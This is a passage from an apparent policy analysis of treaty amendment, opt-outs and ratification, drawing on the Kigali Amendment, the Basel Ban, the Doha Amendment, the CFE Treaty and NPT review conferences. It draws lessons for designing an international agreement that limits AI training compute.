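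Norway kept its opt-out and stayed in the Commission, whereas Japan gave its opt-out up and eventually left. That comparison supports the usual argument that opt-outs let a state refuse one rule without abandoning all the others. Two countries can't prove much, though. Japan stayed for three decades after withdrawing its objection, partly because the research permits served as a substitute, and its whaling interests differed from Norway's. It is also unclear how much Norway's membership helps the moratorium. Norway usefully takes part in the Commission's meetings and scientific work, but it kills whales commercially just as a non-member could.

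American pressure may have achieved more than either legal rule. Japan gave up its objection because keeping it threatened something else it valued. Few states could put similar pressure on the United States or China over an AI limit, except by withholding parts of the chip supply chain.

### When an exemption is tolerable

An opt-out does little harm to a treaty when the other parties can still get most of what they wanted without the state that refuses. The health regulations come close to meeting this condition, because better outbreak reporting in Kenya or Brazil is useful whether or not the United States accepts the same amendment. The whaling ban is further from meeting it, because if the main whaling countries refuse the ban, it mostly binds countries that had already stopped whaling.

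A lower compute threshold would be worse still. In an AI agreement with 90 parties, one leading state might have 55% of the world's AI computing power and its rival 25%. If the leading state opted out of a lower threshold, the change would still bind 89 parties but would cover at most 45% of the computing power. The rival would then have to restrain its developers while its main competitor's continued, so it would probably opt out too. The lower threshold would then cover at most 20% of the computing power, though it would look like a success on a list of acceptances because it would still bind 88 of the 90 parties.

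Drafters could make the lower threshold conditional, so that it bound nobody until the objection period had passed without either leading state objecting. That would keep one leading state from being bound by the limit while its rival was not. It would also turn each leading state's opt-out into a veto, which the opt-out was meant to avoid. Tacit acceptance would still save time, because a leading state would have to object openly by a set date and couldn't leave the change unratified for years.

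An opt-out is easier to live with if the other parties can penalize those who use it. In the spring 2026 talks on Annex VI, for example, Russia opposed giving other parties access to fuel-use data that identified individual ships. As a compromise, the committee let any party require its approval before such data about its own ships went into the shared database. Cyprus, supported by Germany, also wanted to deny other countries' data to any party that withheld its own. A register of AI training runs could work on that principle, since each leading state would badly want to see the other's entries.

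The same approach doesn't work for the limit itself. A state that refuses to share data can lose access to data, but one that refuses a lower threshold gets a more capable model, and its lead grows if the others comply. An AI agreement could safely allow opt-outs from reporting forms and short postponements, like the one-year delay in SOLAS, for parties that need time to build a licensing system. For the threshold, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. Under its procedure, silence counts as approval, and any objection leads to a vote that binds everyone. The leading states would probably accept that only if they could block the vote, because they own most of what the limit restrains.

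## Extending a treaty to something it did not cover: the Kigali Amendment

The parties to an AI agreement may want to limit something that its drafters never considered. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had this problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). As governments phased out CFCs and then HCFCs, makers of refrigerators and air conditioners switched to HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer. But HFCs warm the climate, many of them hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Because the protocol's annexes didn't list HFCs, the parties needed an amendment rather than an adjustment, and they adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

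### Seven years of negotiation

Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first proposal in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico made another in 2010. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), the parties then spent several years discussing whether to form a negotiating group.

Opponents had a reasonable argument that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, since governments had created the Montreal Protocol to protect ozone and the Kyoto Protocol already covered HFC emissions. But the Montreal Protocol had practical advantages. It limits production and consumption, and a government can count the gas that leaves a factory or crosses a border much more easily than the gas that leaks from millions of air conditioners. The protocol also had expert panels, a fund and officials who already dealt with the companies concerned.

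Neither side won this argument. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment within a year and to look first for solutions to the main difficulties, such as funding and the needs of very hot countries. They began to negotiate the proposals themselves in Vienna in July 2016, which *An ambitious agreement to phase-down hydrofluorocarbons* (2016) calls a turning point.

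By then there were four widely differing proposals. The protocol's technology panel estimated what each would achieve in developing countries by 2050. India's would avoid the equivalent of 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and cost the Multilateral Fund between $9.3 billion and $14.2 billion. The North American one would avoid 76 billion tonnes and cost between $3.4 billion and $5.3 billion. India's slower schedule would have cost almost three times as much for about a third of the benefit, presumably because more factories would have adopted HFCs before having to give them up. Limits on AI may also become more expensive if companies build their businesses on an activity before it is limited.

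The dispute over the climate treaties continued in Kigali. Saudi Arabia wanted the text to mention the UN climate convention, and India wanted it to say that the amendment created no extra duties under the Kyoto Protocol. The parties agreed on an article stating that the amendment doesn't exempt HFCs from commitments under either climate treaty. Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, still argued that HFCs fell outside the Montreal Protocol's mandate. It proposed making contributions for HFC work voluntary, but the EU objected. Russia dropped the matter on condition that the meeting's report recorded its position.

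The need for ratification probably made the amendment easier to adopt. A government that thought the ozone treaty should not regulate HFCs could let the amendment pass and decide later whether to ratify it. It would have had much more reason to fight a vote that bound every party.

More than 40 ministers attended, so negotiators couldn't delay by saying they had to consult their capitals. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted developing countries' limits to start a year later, but they settled for having the meeting's report record their preference. The parties adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m. on Saturday 15 October.

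### Four timetables

The protocol already divided its parties into developing and industrial countries, and at Kigali the parties split each group in two. The British government's copy of the text, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2017), sets out the schedules, and a separate decision names the countries with special terms. The cuts and final limits are percentages of each country's baseline.

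| Group | HFC use averaged for the baseline | Share of HCFC baseline added | Freeze | First cut | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | None | 10% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | None | 5% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 2024 | 10% from 2029 | 20% from 2045 |
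| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | 65% | 2028 | 10% from 2032 | 15% from 2047 |

The baseline includes part of each country's earlier HCFC allowance because many countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs. This makes the first limits loose. Suppose a country in the main developing group used HFCs equivalent to 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022, and its HCFC baseline was 20 million. Its HFC baseline is 10 million plus 65% of 20 million, or 23 million. It could more than double its use and still comply with the 2024 "freeze", and after the cut in 2029 it could still use 20.7 million.

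The limits apply to the total warming effect of the gases, so a country can also comply by switching to ones that cause less warming. A tonne of HFC-134a, for example, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. Replacing HFC-134a with the same weight of HFC-32 therefore cuts the amount counted for that gas by more than half.

The later baselines also gave some countries a reason to use more HFCs. The group that includes India knew in 2016 that its allowance would depend on its consumption eight to ten years later. The technology panel had not studied the effect of such late baselines, and Canada complained that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which countries would choose them.

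Very hot countries can postpone their limits, four years at a time, for certain types of equipment that have no suitable alternative. To qualify, a country must have had, over ten years, an average of at least two months a year with average temperatures above 35°C. The Fund won't pay to replace the exempted gases during the postponement, so using this escape clause costs a country money, as it should under Rosendorff and Milner's model. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* reports that no country had made full use of the clause by the end of that year.

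### Who ratified, and when

The amendment needed 20 ratifications, about a tenth of the parties, to enter into force on 1 January 2019. It reached that number on 17 November 2017, 13 months after adoption. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019) lists Mali, Tuvalu, North Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom among the early ratifiers, but not China, India or the United States.

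The low threshold let willing states start on time. Others gained little by waiting, because the schedules had fixed dates and a state that joined late had to meet whatever limit then applied to its group. China's obligations began on 15 September 2021, according to the legal database ChemRadar, and India ratified that same month. China's freeze started in 2024 and India's starts in 2028, so both joined in good time. The US Senate approved ratification by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022, after industrial countries' first cut had taken effect. Congress had already ordered a similar phase-down in a December 2020 law, so ratifying required little more of American companies.

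The number of parties to the amendment rose from 65 at the end of 2018 to 160 in October 2024, when the Ozone Secretariat called for every party to the protocol to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary. The parties missed that target. In November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 that had not were Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Iran, Iraq, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Libya, Monaco, Myanmar, Palestine, Qatar, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Ukraine, Uzbekistan and Yemen.

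Five of those 22 are among the 15 countries that obtained special timetables, so a third of the countries with special terms have still not ratified, compared with 9% of the rest. The concessions may have secured these countries' agreement at the meeting without making them keen to ratify. But the 15 were probably more reluctant to begin with, and ten of them, including India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, did ratify.

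The amendment will ban trade in HFCs with states that haven't accepted it from 2033. That is five years after the later developing group's freeze, which fits China's request for a five-year gap. The ban needed 70 ratifications, which the amendment had by the end of April 2019. States outside the amendment that import their refrigerants have a strong reason to ratify before 2033.

### One ratification for all later cuts

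The Kigali Amendment listed HFCs in a new annex, which made their schedules adjustable. A government that ratified the amendment accepted both the cuts in the text and any stricter cuts that the parties later adopt by vote. The parties can change the warming values assigned to each gas in the same way. Delegates call this approach "start and strengthen", a phrase also used in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali +10 Declaration to Advance Global Atmospheric Protection*.

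The parties have added HFCs to the treaty but have not yet tightened the limits on them. The latest adjustment on the Ozone Secretariat's list dates from 2018, before the amendment was in force. The parties tightened the CFC limits less than three years after agreeing them. The amendment has no equivalent of the review clause that the parties adopted in London in 1990, which set a date for accelerating the cuts. The United States proposed a technology review at Kigali but withdrew the proposal in the last hours. Some delegates thought this didn't matter because the technology panel could raise the subject anyway, though a panel report doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

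Funding is another obstacle. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, which allAfrica reports consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. Based on the figures in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), this covers 41% to 57% of the need that the technology panel estimated. Countries that receive less than they need for the existing cuts are unlikely to vote for faster ones.

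The power to adjust also covers only the 18 listed HFCs, so limiting any other HFC would take another amendment. At Kigali, China got another one, HFC-161, taken off the list because it causes little warming. Switzerland and Norway wanted governments to discourage and report on unlisted HFCs with a significant warming effect, but the parties put that off until the following year. An AI agreement could reduce the need for such amendments by describing a whole class of activity in its annex, as China's drug laws do with synthetic opioids.

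### Effects so far

Full implementation would avoid about 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the UN-backed scientific assessment of ozone depletion cited in The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Governments and campaigners often quote only the upper figure. The estimate is the difference between projected warming with and without the HFC controls. It is too early to learn much about the amendment's actual effect from global emissions, because most developing countries don't have to cut HFCs until 2029.

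The clearest compliance problem involves HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making other refrigerants. It warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The amendment requires factories to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", which leaves much more room for argument than a numerical cap would. Delegates discussed capping emissions at 0.1% of the mass of gas that a production line makes, but Belarus questioned whether anyone could measure them so precisely.

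The unexplained gap of 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes between the two panels' estimates of HFC-23 emissions is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. By comparison, the UN Environment Programme credits the Fund's first 91 national HFC plans with helping to avoid 78 million tonnes. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, acknowledges that HFC-23 emissions have fallen but says they remain far above the reported figures. The parties adopted a decision on the subject in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Until someone finds the source of the gap, nobody can say whether factories are breaking the rules or the estimates are wrong.

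### Adding a new AI risk

Suppose an AI agreement covers only training, and its parties later decide to restrict the use of AI systems to design more powerful ones. Following the Kigali pattern, they would adopt one amendment that defines the activity, adds it to an annex and sets a mild first limit. After states ratified that amendment, the parties would tighten the limit by vote. Two smaller Kigali provisions would also be worth copying. One lets a state apply the rules provisionally before they bind it. The other bars a state from ratifying unless it has accepted the previous amendment, which stops states from picking some additions and skipping others.

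The Kigali Amendment took seven years from proposal to adoption, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, a compute figure in the first proposal would be about 2,000 times too high by the time the parties adopted it. The parties to the Kigali negotiations spent most of the seven years arguing about whether HFCs were a proper subject for the protocol. An AI agreement could avoid some of that by defining its purpose broadly at the start, for example as preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and by requiring the parties to open negotiations on any new risk that its expert panel identifies. It would still depend on governments wanting a deal.

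HFCs were also an easier subject for a treaty than AI. Many companies that used them had already switched refrigerants at least once, and others could sell the replacements. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an institute that campaigns for fast climate action, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that the Montreal Protocol's binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they could tell when the old markets would shrink. American chemical and air-conditioning companies supported ratification. The parties also agreed that the Fund could cover lost profits and compensation for displaced workers at factories that make HFCs in developing countries. An AI developer might welcome a predictable limit, but would have little interest in one that removed its most valuable product, and compensating it would be enormously expensive.

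The threshold of 20 ratifications would also have to change. A country that cuts its HFCs reduces warming a little even if the largest users stay out, but 20 states without advanced AI developers could bring a new AI limit into force without restraining anyone. Drafters could require 20 ratifications, including those of both leading states, as the original Montreal Protocol required its first ratifiers to represent two thirds of consumption. Each leading state could then block the addition of a new risk. Once it had ratified, it could no longer stop the limit from being tightened, unless the voting rule for adjustments gave it a second veto.

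## Getting an amendment ratified, and why so many stall

The Kigali Amendment needed 20 ratifications and got them within 13 months. Most treaties require two thirds or three quarters of the parties to accept an amendment, which can take decades even when their governments voted for the text. Each of the six amendments below was adopted and then stalled, and two of them have not taken effect after more than 20 years.

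| Amendment | Adopted | Acceptances needed | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention, ban on exporting hazardous waste to poorer countries | September 1995 | Three quarters of the parties, on a disputed count | December 2019 | 24 years |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), larger governing board | October 1999 | Two thirds of all members | Not in force | 27 years so far |
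| Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | November 1999 | All 30 parties | Never | Lapsed after 24 years |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, wider scope | July 2005 | Two thirds of the parties | May 2016 | Almost 11 years |
| London Protocol, export of carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed | October 2009 | Two thirds of the parties | Not in force | About 17 years so far |
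| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment | December 2012 | Three quarters of the parties | December 2020 | 8 years |

These six cases are notorious, so they can't show how often amendments stall. Governments amend treaties fairly routinely, and Bélanger and Morin cite a database that records about seven amended environmental agreements a year since 2010. The six amendments stalled for different reasons, so a remedy for one cause may not address another.

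### A climate amendment that took effect on its last day

The Kyoto Protocol's first emission targets covered 2008 to 2012. On 8 December 2012, in Doha, the parties adopted new targets for 2013 to 2020. The new period began 24 days later, but it took almost eight years for the required 144 of the 192 parties to accept the targets. According to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications*, India's acceptance in August 2017 brought the total to 80, and by February 2018 the total was 109 (IISD, 2018).

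Jamaica accepted the Doha Amendment on 1 October 2020, and Nigeria became the 144th party to do so the next day. After the protocol's 90-day wait, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020). That was the last day of the period the amendment governed, so if Nigeria had accepted a day later, the targets would have expired before they became binding.

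Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that most of the countries that still hadn't ratified were developing countries, which had no targets under the amendment. They had little reason to refuse it or to hurry, so opposition doesn't explain much of the delay.

The parties had expected a gap and planned for it. Their decision, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2013), let parties apply the amendment provisionally, before it was in force. Under it, the others would carry out their commitments from January 2013 as far as their national laws allowed. By 2018 the 37 countries with targets had cut their emissions to 25.3% below the 1990 level, more than the collective cut of 18% that the amendment required by 2020. The arrangement was only partly responsible for this,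 since the European Union had its own climate laws, and Japan, Russia and Canada had refused to take on targets for the second period.

The delay did more harm to the rules for changing the targets. The amendment included a quick procedure for a country to tighten its own target, and the change would stand unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected. But because the procedure was part of the amendment, it had to wait for ratification too. Drafters of an AI agreement should put any fast procedure in the original text, for the same reason that tacit acceptance has to be there from the start.

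An earlier amendment to the same protocol had even less effect. In 2006 the parties agreed to give Belarus, at its request, a target for 2008 to 2012. According to the UNFCCC document, this amendment was still not in force when the parties met in Doha, three weeks before the period ended.

### Which parties count under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention regulates trade in hazardous waste. Its Ban Amendment prohibits rich countries (mainly the members of the EU and the OECD) from exporting such waste to all others. Under the convention, an amendment needs acceptance by "three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them", a phrase that makes little sense if read literally. It could mean three quarters of the parties at the time of adoption, or three quarters of the parties when the acceptances come in.

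The convention's secretariat asked the UN's lawyers how to calculate the number of acceptances required. In March 2004 they replied, in advice the Basel Convention has published, that the Secretary-General's usual practice of counting current parties applied. There were then 159 parties, so the ban needed 120 acceptances. The United Nations' *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle sur le contrôle des mouvements transfrontières*, the official record, lists 44 up to that date.

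According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)411* (2011), there were 69 acceptances by July 2011, but the convention had grown to 175 parties. That raised the target to 132. In more than seven years the shortfall had shrunk only from 76 to 63, and at that rate the ban would have entered into force in about 2047.

In October 2011, in a deal brokered by Indonesia and Switzerland, the parties agreed to count only the states that had been parties when the amendment was adopted. The *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a tally by the campaign group Basel Action Network, puts those at 87, which made the target 66 ratifications. The decision, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, reassured reluctant parties that this reading did not compel them to ratify.

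The amendment still took eight more years to get enough acceptances, because those from states that had joined after 1995 no longer counted. The campaign group found that only 51 of the acceptances came from the original 87 parties. Croatia supplied the last acceptance needed in September 2019. If the parties had set the target at 66 but counted every party's acceptance, Chile's would have met it in August 2009.

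The dispute may therefore have caused less delay than it seems. Had the parties settled on the 2011 reading in 1995, and had each state ratified when it did, the ban would have entered into force on the same day. The dispute caused delay only if it discouraged governments from ratifying. That is plausible, since accepting must have seemed pointless when the target was 63 acceptances away and rising, but nobody can measure how large the effect was.

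Entry into force didn't change the position of the holdouts either. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that the ban binds only parties that have consented to it. Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States (which isn't a party to the convention either) were all outside the ban in 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019). The EU had accepted the ban in 1997 and written it into its own law. So the exporters that wanted to stop had mostly done so before the ban took effect, and the others could continue.

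The convention's annexes change much faster. The UN circulated changes to three of them on 1 July 2024, and the parties had six months to refuse. Only Canada, Israel and New Zealand refused, according to the United Nations' *Entry into force of amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025), and the changes then took effect for all the other parties.

### European forces and a linked dispute

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, and several of its members later joined NATO, so limits by bloc no longer made sense. In Istanbul in November 1999, the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty with separate limits for each country. It would enter into force only when all 30 had ratified it.

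At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to reduce them in Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept those promises. Russia replied that the promises were political and had nothing to do with the treaty. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the adapted text. Russia left its main bases in Georgia by the end of 2007, but kept troops in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova.

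In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, which was still the only version in force. It withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response. A dispute over a small number of soldiers in Moldova had blocked an update that nearly everyone agreed was necessary. Because the update never took effect, Russia had a grievance against the old text.

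The refusal to ratify made sense, since it gave NATO leverage over Russia and may have hastened the withdrawal from Georgia. Moldova and Georgia, which were also parties, wanted Russian troops off their soil. But a lower ratification threshold would hardly have saved the adapted treaty, because the states that held back included the United States, Germany, France and Britain, and limits on European armies achieve little without them. If an AI agreement required both the United States and China to ratify changes, either could similarly refuse to ratify a lower compute threshold until the other gave way on chip exports, Taiwan or any other issue.

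### Telling the causes apart

One way to test whether a particular cause stalled an amendment is to ask whether the amendment would have passed without it. The IAEA amendment would enlarge the agency's board from 35 seats to 43 and, once in force, would apply to every member. By June 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed (IAEA, 2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* also lists Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70.

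The agency had about 130 members in 1999, so a threshold fixed at that year's membership would have required about 87 acceptances. The amendment would still have fallen short, even if every state that accepted it had been a member then. Membership growth has widened the shortfall but didn't cause it. Recently, about two states a year have accepted the amendment. At that pace, the remaining 50 acceptances would take another 25 years, provided no other states join the agency.

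Low priority explains more of the delay. A government gains almost nothing by being the seventy-first to accept a larger board, and its diplomats have other things to do. The amendment also requires members to agree first, by 90% majorities, which region each of them belongs to, and they dispute where to put Israel.

Low priority also seems to have held up the nuclear material amendment, which extended a convention on international transport to cover nuclear facilities and material within a country. Ten countries, including Pakistan, Azerbaijan and Kuwait, joined it in one week around a nuclear security summit in Washington in spring 2016, RFE/RL reported. On 8 April Nicaragua became the 102nd of the 152 parties to accept, which met the two-thirds requirement, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. Some of the ten had presumably held back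 their paperwork for the summit. But governments that could finish once a summit gave them a reason were probably not resisting on principle.

Legislatures caused a different kind of delay in the same case. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2008, but the United States didn't ratify it until 2015, after Congress had passed the criminal laws the amendment required. This seven-year delay happened without opponents having to win a vote against the amendment.

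### What a failure to ratify tells the other parties

Governments may also renegotiate a treaty because a signatory hasn't ratified it. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, argue that states change a treaty when they learn something they didn't know when they negotiated it, and that failure to ratify is credible evidence that a signatory is unhappy with the terms. When China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, for example, the parties learned that they would have to offer money, and they created the Multilateral Fund.

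Laurens and colleagues tested this on 371 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. They recorded every later protocol and amendment, and used a statistical model of waiting times to estimate what makes the next change come sooner. The model allows for repeated changes to one treaty and for the 62% of treaties that had not changed by the end of 2015. For each treaty, they measured the share of original signatories that had not ratified it a year earlier.

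That share was very strongly associated with change. In the main version of the model, a treaty that none of its signatories had ratified changed at about 26 times the rate of an otherwise similar one that all of them had ratified. Few real treaties are at either extreme, but the same estimate implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of signatories that haven't ratified goes with a nearly 40% higher rate of change. Treaties that attracted many later members also changed more often.

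The results for treaty design are more mixed. Laurens and colleagues found that amendment clauses roughly doubled the overall rate of change and increased the rate of amendments alone about fivefold. A regular meeting of the parties had no clear effect in the full sample, but it did once they removed extreme cases or analysed protocols and amendments separately. The most frequently changed treaty, MARPOL, was counted as having no such meeting. Committees of scientists and other outsiders made no detectable difference, which suggests that an expert panel may not get an AI limit revised without help from the voting rules.

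The study counts changes that governments adopted, even if they never entered into force, so it would count the Doha Amendment as a success from 2012. It also defines non-ratification as failure to ratify the original treaty, so it doesn't show that a stalled amendment leads to a better one. But a powerful state can probably gain by holding back, because the others may improve the terms to bring it in. A leading AI state that signed an agreement and then delayed ratifying it would be in a strong bargaining position.

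### Remedies and what they cost

Counting only the states that were parties at adoption stops the required number of acceptances from rising, and the rule is easy to write into a treaty. But when the Basel Ban entered into force, 97 of the 187 parties had accepted it, and only 66 of those acceptances, equal to just over a third of the membership, counted towards the threshold. An old membership list can also give lasting influence to states that no longer matter much to the subject. In AI, a state might go from having no advanced developers to having several within a few years.

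An alternative is to require every new member to accept all pending amendments when it joins. New members then add to the number of acceptances as well as to the total membership. By mid-2011, 88 states had joined the Basel Convention since 1995. If each had accepted the ban on joining, only 44 of the original 87 would have had to ratify it to reach the threshold, which rises with membership and was then 132. At least 44 probably had by the end of 2011. The drawback is that some states might have stayed out of the convention. An AI agreement could withstand losing a few small members that way, but not a state with its own chip industry.

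A low threshold worked for Kigali, but it does not guarantee entry into force. The Basel Convention's 1999 protocol on liability for damage needs only 20 ratifications and has 12, according to SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation. A low threshold helps when a group of governments wants to start, but few were willing in this case. It also lets an amendment enter into force without the states whose conduct it was meant to change.

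Provisional application lets willing states apply an amendment before enough parties have ratified it. The London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, prohibits the export of waste for dumping, including carbon dioxide shipped abroad for burial under the seabed. The parties adopted an amendment to permit these carbon dioxide exports, but ten years later only a handful had accepted it. In 2019 the parties agreed that any two countries could apply it provisionally if they notified the others, and Belgium and Denmark did so for a first shipment in 2023.

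Provisional application suits a rule that permits something, since two countries that want to trade can go ahead. It would help if the parties to an AI agreement wanted to loosen a limit that had proved too strict. It is much weaker for tightening a limit. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party, without giving a year's notice. A government could apply a lower compute threshold until its developers were ready for a larger training run and then stop. Some countries' constitutions restrict or rule out provisional application, and where it is available, it makes ratification much less urgent.

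A deadline might restore that urgency, but only if something happens when it passes. At Doha the parties called on each other to ratify "as soon as possible", with no consequence for those that didn't. If the amendment lapses at the deadline, its opponents can defeat it by waiting. If a party that misses the deadline must leave the treaty, as the tropical timber agreement provides, the others risk losing a member they need. A milder penalty would be to suspend a late party's vote, or its access to other parties' reports on training runs, until it ratified or openly refused. This should work well on governments that have merely not got round to ratifying, but it won't move one that is holding out for a concession.

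### The case for making governments ratify

The strongest defence of ratification is that it makes governments prepare. A treaty that limits AI training can't be enforced until each state has a licensing law, inspectors with a legal right to enter data centres, and penalties for developers that break the rules. Congress took frustratingly long to act on the nuclear material amendment, but when the United States ratified, it could prosecute the offences concerned. If a vote abroad had bound the United States in 2005, it might have been in breach for a decade.

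Ratification also lets a legislature refuse an amendment. Some analysts cited by Bélanger and Morin welcome ways around the "tyranny of consensus", but binding a state without its consent would be serious in an AI agreement. A lower threshold could close down a valuable industry, and voters who never had a say might elect a government that promised to leave the agreement. Yet in the cases above, hardly any legislature seems to have examined an amendment and rejected it. Most of the governments that failed to accept an amendment never got as far as a legislative decision, so it is hard to call their failure to ratify democratic control.

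The wait for ratification may even do some good in other countries. *Before Ratification*, an article on when treaties affect domestic policy, argues that states can change their policies before anyone has ratified a treaty, to help bring it into force. A government that wants another to ratify can first adopt policies that benefit the groups whose support is decisive in the other country. The article concludes that studies which look only at what happens after ratification underestimate what treaties achieve. In AI, for example, China might open some data centres to foreign inspectors while the US Senate was still debating, to win over senators who doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

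These benefits are largest when an amendment creates a new kind of duty, such as inspecting the use of AI systems as well as their training, and small when it only changes a number. If a country licenses training runs above the treaty's limit, its legislature can write the licensing law to refer to the limit "as currently in force", so that the regulator can apply a lower limit the day after it changes. Legislators would have to agree to these automatic changes in advance, including any large reductions. The US Senate in particular might refuse, or approve only if the American government keeps a veto over each reduction.

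## Using review conferences and agreed interpretations: the nuclear and biological weapons treaties

The parties to the main nuclear and biological weapons treaties have never amended either one. Instead, they have tried to keep the treaties current through review conferences, held about every five years, and through agreed interpretations of the existing text. Neither method needs ratification, so both avoid the delays that held up the Basel and Kyoto amendments, but in practice both need almost all parties to agree.

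The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The others have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its parties.

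### What a review conference has the power to do

Article VIII of the NPT required a conference five years after the treaty entered into force, and let a majority of the parties call further ones at five-year intervals. Article XII of the BWC is very similar. Under both articles, the conferences check that the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised". The BWC article, which UNODA quotes in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, also requires the parties to consider "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", an instruction that the NPT lacks.

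Neither clause lets a conference change the treaty. The parties can discuss compliance, recommend action, record a shared understanding or set up a working group, but a state that ignores a recommendation hasn't broken the treaty. The parties can also start negotiations. In November 2026 the parties to a convention on conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding, and procedural disputes kept them from reviewing how the existing convention was working.

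Formal change to the NPT is close to impossible. Under Article VIII, which the disarmament campaign Proposition One reproduces, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, now 96 of 191. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sat on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when the proposal was circulated. All of those states must then ratify the amendment before it can enter into force, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. The board has 35 seats, some of them held by nuclear-weapon states, so more than 30 governments could each block an amendment by voting against it or not ratifying it. If the stalled amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats takes effect, several more governments will be able to block changes.

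The BWC's amendment rule is much easier to meet. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an amendment takes effect for the parties that accept it once a majority have done so. That would mean 95 of the 189 parties counted in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). But this rule would still leave some parties under the old text and others under the new one, which is a bad outcome for a ban on a whole class of weapons.

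Neither treaty requires its review conferences to act by consensus. The rules of procedure for NPT conferences allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if attempts at general agreement fail, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. They would gain little from such a vote. If 186 parties voted to tell the nuclear-weapon states to disarm by 2035 and those five voted against, the five would have no new obligation, and the parties would learn nothing new about each other's positions.

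### The vote that made the nuclear treaty permanent

One NPT conference had the power to bind all parties. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and Article X required a conference to then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. No state would have to ratify the decision.

By the time the parties met in 1995, most wanted the treaty to continue, and the nuclear-weapon states particularly wanted it to continue indefinitely. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that this gave the other states leverage. They agreed to an indefinite extension as part of a package that included principles and objectives for disarmament, a stronger review process, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons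 of mass destruction.

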